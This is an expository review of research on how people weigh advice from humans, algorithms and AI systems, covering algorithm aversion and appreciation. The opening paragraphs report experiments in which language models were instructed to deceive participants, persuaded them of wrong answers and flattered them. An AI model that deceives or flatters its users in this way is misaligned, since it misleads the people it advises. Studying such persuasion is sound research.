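Participants without feedback noticed some of the models' errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, models persuaded participants who disagreed with them 81% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 48% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. But people who had resisted several false claims didn't become more sceptical of the model, and followed it as readily in the last conversation as people whose model had always been right. In the second experiment, participants rated the model that was always right as making fewer errors than the others, but didn't follow it any more than the others.

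The design also kept participants from using agreement to judge the model's accuracy, as Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had done. Participants had been wrong on exactly half of the first four questions, and the model agreed with them on half, regardless of how accurate it was. In the formula, agreement reveals nothing about the advisor when the judge is right 50% of the time. People who are usually right could learn a little more from it.

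Jones and colleagues describe three clues that might have let Yaniv and Kleinberger's judges recognize good advice without feedback. An advisor who gives a very wide range of dates probably isn't sure, one who dates the US Constitution to 1450 clearly knows little, and one who says 1778 may remind the judge of something they half know. A choice between two answers offers fewer such clues, and a fluent explanation can make an implausible answer seem reasonable.

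People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not. The model also persuaded participants more often when its first message flattered them. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this doesn't prove that flattery caused people to switch.

People who discovered that a model was unreliable could not tell why. In the first experiment, they thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. A principal who notices bad recommendations may also not know whether the system lacks information or is pursuing a different goal, and would need to respond differently in each case.

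Five short conversations in one sitting can't show what happens over years of use, when people have more chances to notice errors but also more time to stop checking. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university. Those in the fourth were a broader group of American adults, with an average age of 37, but they all received feedback, so the finding about people without feedback comes only from students. Nobody earned money for correct answers, which may have made people less careful. The researchers also told the models to give wrong answers, and a model that is wrong every time should be easier to detect than one that is wrong on only a few questions.

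### How advice changes later initial estimates

The weight of advice measures the effect of advice on only one question at a time. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze and colleagues asked whether advice on one question also changes the judge's initial estimate on the next, made before receiving any advice on it.

In their first experiment, 189 students estimated the distances between European capitals. They answered ten questions alone and then 20 more with advice from the same advisor each time, with advice from a different advisor each time, or without advice. The table shows the average error of their initial estimates, as a percentage of the true distance.

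| Source of advice | First phase, no advice | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed advisor | 60% | 49% |
| A different advisor each time | 66% | 46% |
| Nobody | 65% | 70% |

In the second phase, both groups with advice made significantly better initial estimates than the group without it. Adjusting those estimates toward the advice on each question reduced the error by only another 5 points. Schultze and colleagues calculate that the improvement in initial estimates, which the weight of advice does not measure, accounted for about 83% of the total benefit of advice.

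This could be learning, in which judges get better at the task, or carry-over, in which they take on the advisor's habits, good or bad. Distinguishing them requires knowing what happens after bad advice. In the third experiment, students received advice on distances from either the most or the least accurate of 76 earlier participants. With the best advisor, the average error of their initial estimates fell from about 62% to 34%. With the worst, the change from about 61% to 66% was not significant. Telling students how the advisor had ranked made no significant difference to these results, so they apparently recognized the bad advice on their own.

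The results were similar in the second experiment, in which students estimated the weight of objects such as a hammer or an umbrella. Their initial estimates were off by an average of 84% after advice from the best advisor, 235% after advice from the worst and 199% with no advice. The last two figures did not differ significantly.

Schultze and colleagues interpret this as learning. They propose that judges notice when their own estimates are generally higher or lower than the advisor's and shift their whole scale to match. An additional analysis supports this, because advice mainly corrected the general size of people's estimates and did little to improve their sense of which distances or weights were larger.

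Adopting an advisor's scale improves a judge's estimates only if that scale is better than the judge's own, and it could also pass on the advisor's bias. The students seem to have resisted the worst advisors, whose errors averaged 146% for distances and 523% for weights. However, the initial estimates of students with bad advisors were somewhat worse in every comparison, and the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. An AI system whose forecasts are consistently 20% too high would also be much harder to recognize as wrong than these advisors were.

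The experiments show both learning and carry-over when the advice is good, but they leave open how much people absorb from plausible but wrong advice. Schultze and colleagues acknowledge that such advice might do harm, especially on difficult tasks where judges can't easily assess it. They did not test how long the effect lasts, though they expect it to be fairly stable.

Carry-over can also make a judge look more independent than they are. Suppose a judge would originally have estimated a distance at 1,000 km but, after hearing many estimates from an advisor whose figures run higher, now gives an initial estimate of 1,300 km. The advisor says 1,500 km, and the judge settles on 1,340 km. The weight of advice is 40/200 = 0.2, which looks like heavy discounting. But the judge has moved 340 of the 500 km between their original estimate and the advisor's, or 68% of the way. Schultze and colleagues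 suggest that this may explain part of the egocentric discounting in experiments that use the same kind of question throughout, because judges who have already adjusted their initial estimates may see no need to adjust again. To detect the full influence, a researcher would need to know what the judge thought before the first piece of advice.

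## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, language models persuaded people more often than human advisors did. Most psychologists would once have expected the reverse. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as parole violations better than experts did, but the experts didn't believe it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes how anecdotes like this became accepted wisdom decades before anyone tested whether people distrust algorithms.

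Algorithm aversion means relying on an algorithm less than on a human whose advice is no better. Algorithm appreciation means relying more on the same advice when it appears to come from an algorithm rather than a person.

The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation compared different things, although the two terms sound like opposites. In the aversion experiments, participants bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own, after some of them had seen the model make mistakes. In the appreciation experiments, everyone received the same numerical advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Researchers then measured how far each group moved their estimates toward the advice.

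The algorithms in both sets of experiments were formulas with a handful of inputs or plain averages of other people's guesses, nothing like a modern AI system. The early results therefore don't establish how people respond to advice from today's systems.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with almost 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done, using application details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Participants then chose to be paid for either their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, and could not mix the two. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

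Before this choice, the researchers randomly varied what participants experienced. Some saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how accurate they were. The rest did both or neither.

People who had seen the model's results were less willing to bet on it. Seeing their own results did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of those who had seen both the model and the human forecast had watched the model do better, yet this group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast.

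Judging from the published test statistics, that gap was about 40 percentage points in the first study and a little over 20 points when the human forecaster was another participant. It was only about 15 points in two studies about ranking US states by number of airline passengers, but the model's advantage was much larger there, since the humans made almost twice as much error as the model. One of these two studies, with 1,036 people, also asked how likely each forecaster was to be exactly right. Among people who rated the model higher than themselves, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

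It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model. In the same study, those with no experience expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six exactly right. After seeing some of its results, people lowered their estimate to about 15. Most people who felt equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model err. That choice was harder to justify, because the human forecasters ranked only about two states exactly right.

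The effect was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study among people who had seen the model outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues had also found weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they repeated the airline study with a much larger sample. They did not test a model many times more accurate than the human, which is the comparison that matters most for some current AI systems.

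### Accepting an algorithm that people can adjust

Participants in these studies had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers asked whether people would accept a model more readily if they could change its output a little. Participants forecast high school students' percentiles on a maths test, or the airline ranks of US states. The instructions gave the model's average error, which was 17.5 percentiles in the maths task. The table shows how many people chose to use the model for 20 forecasts.

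| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Maths scores, 288 people | Airline ranks, 1,040 people | Maths scores, 816 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Change ten of the 20 by any amount | 73% | 77% | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 | 76% | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 | – | 75% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 | – | – | 68% |

The bottom row is the most informative because an adjustment of 2 percentiles attracted almost as many people as an adjustment of 10, even though it makes almost no difference to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5. People allowed to adjust by 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.3 on average. People seem to want some say in the result without caring much how large it is.

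Being able to adjust the model also made people more tolerant of its errors. In a fourth study, 818 people used the model for ten forecasts and then learned how accurate those forecasts were. Some had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, and only they became significantly less satisfied and less confident after the feedback, although their forecasts were, if anything, slightly more accurate than everyone else's. When participants chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged.

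The first maths study also allows a rough comparison with the weight of advice. The forecasts of people who didn't see the model's forecast differed from it by 18.7 percentiles on average. For those who saw it and could use it however they liked, the difference was 8.2 percentiles. They had closed about 56% of the gap, more than most judges do. But they saw the model's forecast before forming their own estimate, and people without an initial estimate generally end up closer to advice.

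Dietvorst and colleagues therefore recommend letting forecasters make small adjustments. This is good advice when the model is better than the people using it, as it was here. But the finding also means that a history of small edits is poor evidence that a person is directing a system's output. Someone who changes each proposal by 1% accepts nearly all of it, yet may feel much more in charge than someone who approves it unchanged.

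### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues wanted to separate distrust of algorithms from people's usual preference for their own opinions. They used the judge-advisor design and gave every participant the same advice, varying only whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from people.

In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound off his true weight. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully describe the advice either as an algorithm's output or as the average of other people's estimates. Later experiments used forecasts of songs' positions in the American charts and predictions of how much a fictional man or woman would like a possible date. The table gives the average weight of advice under each label.

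| Task | Labelled as an algorithm's | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' chart positions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Attraction to a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A stranger's weight, with one other participant as the human source | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In each case, the algorithm label added between 12 and 16 percentage points. The label also increased people's confidence. In the first experiment, their stated chance of being within 10 pounds of the truth rose by almost 9 points after advice from "an algorithm" and by about 4 after the same advice from "participants". People more comfortable with numbers gave the algorithm more weight, but older people gave it no less weight than younger people did. Bogert and colleagues later found a similar preference in experiments with photographs of crowds, at least on the hard photographs.

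Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgment and decision making, to predict the results of the dating experiment, with a possible $100 prize for accuracy. The researchers expected people to give human advice about 14 points more weight than algorithmic advice. But people gave human advice about 11 points less weight, and senior researchers' predictions were as inaccurate as those of graduate students.

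The preference also held when people could compare the two sources directly. Of 52 students who could choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant on the man's weight, 39 chose the algorithm.

These results don't show an irrational attraction to algorithms, because the label "algorithm" may suggest more data or better methods than an anonymous stranger has. Judges who believe that should give the advice more weight. The human alternative was also weak, since none of these experiments compared the algorithm with an expert.

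### National security professionals

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups estimated the man's weight and the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017.

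As before, the online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, on average less than the usual 0.3. This is the ordinary discounting of advice, but unusually strong, rather than a particular dislike of algorithms. Professional experience doesn't always have this effect, since the British doctors in the cancer-risk study gave an algorithm a weight of 0.54.

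When the advice had the algorithm label, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they ignored the algorithm. The result is real, but it rests on only three events, and the advice was much more accurate on some than on others. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts by squared error, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, but 1.55 on the sanctions, which it gave only a 12% chance and which happened two days before the deadline. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.50 that anyone would have scored by answering "50%" to all three questions. The advice may still have been better than the professionals' own forecasts, but with three different events, ignoring it could easily have made them more accurate.

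### Visible errors

One explanation for the conflict is that people like algorithms until they see one fail. Logg and colleagues favour this explanation and point out that it fits the data from *Algorithm Aversion*, where participants either preferred the model to the human or were indifferent before they saw any results. Other researchers often cite those studies as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which Dietvorst and colleagues never claimed.

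Seeing an algorithm's errors does not always make people averse to its advice. *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies designed to give participants feedback showing that an algorithm was good but not perfect. The researchers had planned to reduce aversion by offering hybrid advice, which combines human and algorithmic judgment, but they found no aversion. Participants discounted the same advice less when they thought it came at least partly from an algorithm, and they gave hybrid advice no more weight than purely algorithmic advice.

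In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, a mixed record reduced the language model's influence much more than the human advisors'. This is the asymmetry that Dietvorst and colleagues described. But the model had started with much more influence, and even after its errors people followed it at least as often as they followed a human with the same record.

The way people had to respond may explain some of the remaining difference. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out that an all-or-nothing choice can't distinguish strong trust from moderate trust. In that experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, received a machine's recommendation and revised their estimates. After every trial, the screen showed how far off they and the machine had been. The most common strategy was still averaging the two estimates. The experiment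 had no human advisor for comparison, but people who can see a machine's errors evidently don't stop using its advice when they can follow it partially.

### One's own judgment or someone else's

People may also look averse to algorithms because the alternative is their own opinion. A judge might give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and the same advice from other people a weight of 0.30, as in the first weight-guessing experiment. This judge favours the algorithm over other people but still gives their own estimate a weight of 0.55, so they might well pick their own estimate if they had to choose between it and the algorithm's. An observer who saw only that choice could mistake ordinary egocentric discounting for a dislike of algorithms.

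Logg and colleagues tested this with the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion*. Before making any estimate, 403 people chose which forecast would determine their bonus. In the group choosing between a statistical model and another participant's forecast, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% in the group choosing between the model and their own forecast. Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups (3.8 and 3.7 on a five-point scale), but people were more confident in their own forecast (2.9) than in another participant's (2.5). The instructions called the model sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts", which probably raised both percentages.

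In one of the admissions studies, some participants earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual 5. They were less likely than other participants to choose the model. They were no less confident in the model, but they were more confident in themselves.

Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, however, because seeing the model err also made people less willing to choose it over another participant, although the effect was smaller.

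Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* credits a different proposal about self and other to Castelo and colleagues. They suggest that Logg's participants were deciding about other people, while participants in research on aversion were deciding for themselves. This may help explain studies of patients or shoppers. It does little to explain the difference between Logg's experiments and Dietvorst's, since Dietvorst's participants, who forecast other people's grades or the number of airline passengers in Ohio, were not deciding for themselves either.

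### Capability and personal treatment

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a broader explanation based on the task. They propose that people prefer AI to humans only when they see the AI as more capable at the task and don't think the task requires treating someone as an individual. Predicting traffic might meet both conditions, while deciding how to treat a patient's depression might meet neither.

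They tested this in a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. Results are in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and positive values mean that people favoured AI. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The average was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) where both conditions held and −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37) otherwise.

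The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a finer breakdown. One version splits the studies at the median on each condition, which slightly changes the averages.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Whether an AI seems capable strongly affects how people respond to it when the task is impersonal, but has almost no effect when they want personal treatment. Results also vary a lot within each cell. In the top left cell, 80% of new studies are expected to fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so a study with a capable-seeming AI and an impersonal task could still find mild aversion.

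Logg's dating experiment doesn't fit this explanation well. Whether one particular person will find another attractive seems a very personal question, yet people gave more weight to the algorithm. Perhaps they saw it as a prediction problem and not as a matter of treating anybody personally. If so, the explanation depends on how people see a task, which can be hard to know in advance.

Part of the −0.50 is also not algorithm aversion as defined here, because preferring a human is consistent with believing that a human would do the job better, and sometimes that belief was true. The articles date from 2000 to 2022 and cover job interviews, self-driving cars, news stories and restaurant robots as well as advice. In many of these studies, people imagined an AI system interviewing, driving or treating them. A person who dislikes the idea of an AI interviewer may still be willing to take an AI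 system's advice about whom to hire.

### Changes over time

Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), looked only at consumers and found that their resistance to AI had declined. It covered 440 results from 76,142 people, who on average responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (d = −0.21). In the published results tables, the average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for later ones.

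The decline in aversion went furthest in people's judgments of AI's competence and performance, which were neutral in the later studies (0.02). Their feelings about it (−0.17) and behaviour toward it (−0.19) were still somewhat negative.

Several of the breakdowns in the tables help to connect the older experiments:

| What the studies had in common | Average d |
|---|---|
| Human alternative was an expert | −0.27 |
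| Human alternative was not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI acted with extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI had limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| AI performed better than the human | −0.11 |
| AI performed as well as the human | −0.23 |
| AI performed worse | −0.53 |

About four fifths of the results came from comparisons with a human expert, while Logg's participants compared the algorithm with ordinary people. That alone could explain much of the disagreement between the two literatures. The difference in autonomy fits the finding that people accept a model more readily if they can change its output. The figure of −0.23 for equal performance is the closest result to algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because people favoured humans who were no better than the AI. However, most of the 440 results came from studies with no information about relative performance.

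*Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela works, says that resistance has fallen especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The data can't show much about that period, because the latest publications are from 2023 and researchers must have run many of those studies earlier. The decline from −0.42 to −0.12 happened mostly before people had any experience with chatbots. Some of the decline may also reflect changes in which products and tasks researchers chose to study.

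Business operations and management had one of the mildest averages, at −0.12, not clearly different from zero. Legal matters and public safety averaged −0.45. So even the older evidence gives little reason to expect strong resistance to AI in ordinary management, and in most of the newer advice experiments, including those with language models, people favour AI.

### Imagined and real decisions

Another possible explanation for the conflict is that people say they would prefer a human when they imagine a decision, but rely on the algorithm when they have to produce an answer. The title of a 2024 preprint by Logg and Schlund, cited by Cillo and colleagues, calls this difference between hypothetical and real judgments "a simple explanation."

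Some older studies fit this pattern. Logg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people imagined being patients and followed a recommendation about an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Participants in Logg and colleagues' own experiments made real estimates, often with a chance of winning money, and favoured the algorithm. Stated trust can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites research that found large differences between how much people said they trusted a conversational bot and how much they used its help.

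Participants in the *Algorithm Aversion* studies made real forecasts and lost real money by avoiding the model, so their aversion wasn't just a stated attitude. The meta-analyses also give little support to the idea that aversion is weaker when people have real incentives or when studies measure behaviour. In the consumer data, the average effect was −0.16 when participants had a real incentive and −0.22 when they didn't. It was −0.14 in studies that measured behaviour and −0.23 in the rest. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant. Qin and colleagues found the opposite of the expected pattern, with appreciation stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour.

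These comparisons are indirect, since studies with real stakes differ from hypothetical ones in many other ways. A proper test would give everyone the same task, algorithm and human advisor, and randomly assign some people to imagine the decision and others to make it.

Language models show a similar reversal. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), eight models saw how a human expert and an algorithm had performed on six tasks, then bet on either the expert or the algorithm. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the language model was significantly more likely to back the stronger performer when it was the algorithm. Three combinations showed the opposite bias. This reversed the pattern in the paper's first study. If an organization uses an AI system to weigh advice from people and other AI systems, a preference for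 algorithms could influence the system's recommendation before any human sees it.

### Appreciation and discounting at the same time

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it far too little, because algorithm appreciation and egocentric discounting refer to different comparisons. Researchers detect appreciation by comparing the weight people give the same advice when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm with the weight they give it when it is labeled as coming from a person. They detect egocentric discounting by comparing the weight people give advice with the weight it deserves.

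In their final experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people where the advice they received came from. For some, the source was one person picked at random from 314 earlier participants, and for others it was an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. The average weight on the advice was 0.24 for the person and 0.34 for the algorithm, so participants showed algorithm appreciation.

Advice from one person who is as accurate as the decision maker should get a weight of 0.5. If the algorithm averages 314 people's estimates and their errors are independent, its advice should get 314/315, or practically 1. People gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's, but by this standard they underweighted it more, by 0.66 compared with 0.26.

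If the judge's unaided error variance is 100 and the estimates have no shared bias, giving the person's advice a weight of 0.24 reduces the variance to about 64, while the best weight would reduce it to 50. Giving the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 reduces the variance to about 44, while the best weight would reduce it to less than 1.

The same preference can cause the opposite mistake when the algorithm is poor. If its typical error is twice the judge's, its advice should get a weight of only 0.2. A judge who gives it 0.34 because of the label relies on it too much, even though they still give their own estimate nearly twice as much weight.

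## Whether the results hold for managers, officials and real stakes

Most of the judges in these experiments have been students or online workers guessing quantities for small rewards. A principal usually has more experience, has more to lose, and can question an AI advisor instead of only reading its number. Experience alone doesn't consistently raise or lower the weight people give advice. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment gave it unusually little weight, while the British doctors gave a cancer-risk algorithm more weight than most judges give any advisor.

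### A month's salary on television

The Norwegian television game show "Alle mot 1" ("All against 1") works much like a judge-advisor experiment. A contestant estimates something odd, such as how many metres a cow will walk in 24 hours, and wins the round if the estimate is closer to the truth than the average guess of viewers playing along in an app. Three times per episode, the contestant can get advice after making an initial estimate and then change the answer. The advice comes once from family or friends, once from celebrities in the studio, and once from the app players in the contestant's home town.

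*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) analysed five seasons of the show, with 49 contestants and 144 usable pieces of advice. The average weight of advice was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.64), well above the 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. Contestants adopted the advice completely 22% of the time and ignored it 12% of the time. In the laboratory studies used for comparison, people adopted advice completely 2 to 13% of the time and ignored it 25 to 60% of the time.

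By the last round, contestants were playing for about a month's Norwegian salary on average, and they saved most of their advice for the late rounds, when more money was at stake. But among the 39 contestants with usable data from the last round, those playing for more money gave the advice no more weight (r = 0.001). This doesn't rule out an effect of stakes, because the sample is small and includes no one playing for low stakes. Even the lowest final stake, 3,000 kroner (about $300), was far more than a typical experiment pays.

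Løhre and Halkjelsvik consider several other explanations:

- **The audience.** Hundreds of thousands of people were watching, and a contestant who ignored their own family's advice might have looked ungrateful. Adopting the advice also let them share the blame for a wrong answer.
- **Choice.** Contestants decided when to ask for help, and people tend to follow advice more when they have asked for it. However, the weight was no higher in the early rounds (0.54), when asking was optional, than in the last round (0.59), when most contestants had to use their remaining advice or lose it.
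- **Conversation.** The advisors in the studio usually explained their estimates.
- **Difficulty.** Nobody is an expert on how many balloons a radio-controlled car can pop in 90 seconds.

Data from the show can't separate the effects of most of these possible causes, because every round had an audience and strange questions. Conversation seems unlikely to be the main cause, since the home-town average came without any explanation and still got a weight of 0.61. Advice from family and friends got a weight of 0.53 and advice from celebrities 0.63, and the three weights did not differ significantly.

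Deferring to advice did almost nothing for contestants' accuracy. With or without it, they were off by about 22% of the length of the answer scale. If they had always averaged their own estimate with the advisor's, they would have been off by 21%. Advice helped so little because contestants and advisors tended to err in the same direction, with both too high or both too low in 117 of 147 cases. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, that much agreement implies a correlation of about 0.8 between them. Averaging two equally accurate estimates then leaves 90% of the error variance, compared with 50% when the errors are independent.

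Løhre and Halkjelsvik suggest that contestants may still have severely underweighted the home-town advice, because an average of hundreds or thousands of people should get a weight close to 1. But in their data the home-town averages were no more accurate than the contestants, since averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. The right weight is also unclear because the aim of the game was to beat the viewers, not to be as accurate as possible.

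### Executives forecasting a share price

In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) tested people much closer to a principal. About 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, the researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone. Afterwards, everyone forecast again.

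| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked with peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up about $5.11 | Down about $2.20 |
| Confidence | Rose | Fell |
| Accuracy | Worse than before | Better than before |

The random assignment makes this good evidence that the two kinds of consultation affected the executives differently. The accuracy result is harder to generalize, because it depends on how one stock performed. Raising the forecasts made them worse and lowering them made them better, so most must have been too high to begin with. If the stock had done better than people expected, the same shifts would have made the ChatGPT group's forecasts more accurate and the peer group's less accurate. The version of ChatGPT also had no live market data, a limitation that is no longer typical.

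The researchers measured confidence indirectly, by counting forecasts with decimals, on the theory that someone who predicts $131.62 is claiming more precision than someone who predicts $130. This is reasonable for a number someone came up with alone, but an executive who copied a figure from ChatGPT would have copied its decimals too, without necessarily feeling more confident.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations, including ChatGPT's reliance on a rising price history, the authority of its detailed answers, and people's wish not to look naive in front of colleagues, but the experiment didn't test these separately. They also recommend combining AI advice with discussion among people. That may be sensible, but neither group did both, so the experiment doesn't show whether discussion would have corrected the optimism ChatGPT encouraged or spread it to other participants.

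The dollar figures can't be read as weights of advice because a conversation may contain several recommended numbers or none. The experiment shows that experienced people change a forecast after talking to an AI system, but not how far they move toward its view.

### Cadets, officials and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all aged 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

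In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The advice was correct in about half of those trials, so the rates when it was wrong are roughly twice as high, with regression estimates of 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training, which includes working with AI, may have helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. A simpler possibility is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to follow advice. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice trials measure skill only roughly. The two groups were also surveyed three years apart, the public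 in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when they read that the advisor, either an AI system or a human analyst, had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they read that the advisor was still being tested. For the public, the difference was negligible. Whether the advisor was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and interpret this as algorithm aversion. The figures probably greatly overstate any such aversion. They say the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier trials, about 44% of them with AI advice. That makes about 520 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516, so it seems to include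 trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and saw the AI confirm it, would then count as having rejected correct advice.

The cadets were still training to become officers, and they earned a little course credit for taking part. The experiment provides evidence about quick perceptual judgments by well-prepared young people. A general deciding whether to approve a plan has more time, more advisors and more responsibility for the outcome.

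Officials may also follow advice selectively, which an average would hide. In two experiments about public-sector decisions, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But in the experiment that varied the teacher's ethnic background, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. An official who did this could have a modest average weight of advice but still use advice mainly to confirm a prejudice.

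### A company's AI and a personal AI

A manager may well ask a second AI system about the first one's recommendation. Liu and Sinchaisri tested this in the City Manager Game, in which participants forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. The table gives the weights that best fit all participants' final forecasts.

| Advice shown | Weight on company's AI | Weight on personal AI | Weight on human expert | Weight on own forecast |
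|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's AI | 0.65 | – | – | 0.35 |
| Personal AI | – | 0.55 | – | 0.45 |
| Human expert | – | – | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Both AI systems | 0.37 | 0.28 | – | 0.35 |

When both systems gave advice, participants gave their own forecast as much weight as when they heard only from the company's AI. The second system seems to have reduced the first system's influence rather than the participants' own. Similarly, in experiments that Jaquiery describes, judges treated all the advice as a single outside opinion. However, every participant saw the tasks in the same order, so the tasks themselves could also have caused the change.

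People look much more deferential under the fitted weights than under the usual measure, the weight of advice. When Liu and Sinchaisri averaged the weight of advice across rounds, they got 0.38 for the company's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. These figures are close to the laboratory norm, and they rank the three advisors in a different order than the fitted weights do.

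The two methods give different results because the fitted weight depends mostly on the rounds in which the advice was far from the participant's forecast. Suppose a participant moves 1 unit toward advice that is 10 units away, and 70 units toward advice that is 100 units away. The weights are 0.1 and 0.7, which average 0.4, but the single weight that best fits both rounds is 0.69. The average describes a typical round, while the fitted weight describes the rounds where the advice could change the forecast most, which may be the ones that matter to an organization. The uncertainty ranges for the fitted weights are wide, for example 0.42 to 0.79 for the company's AI, so the experiment can't show which advisor people followed most.

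In another part of the game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters. With ten characters, they obtained it in 30% of rounds under a ten-second limit and 20% under an eight-second limit. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in ten opportunities, and three always did. A standard trial shows participants the advice automatically, so it doesn't measure this difference. Two principals who would give a second opinion the same weight may differ in whether they ever ask for one.

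The participants were people completing a university course assignment, not city managers. Their advice consisted of numbers that the researchers had prepared in advance. They learned the correct answer after each of these rounds, which few managers do.

### Panels of AI advisors

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied larger groups of AI advisors. In their main study, 260 Japanese crowdworkers each made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. After giving an initial answer, each participant heard from one, three or five AI advisors. Each advisor was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and a language model wrote its explanations.

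With three advisors instead of one, average accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. Predictions about reoffending did not improve significantly. Five advisors were not significantly better than one in any of the three tasks.

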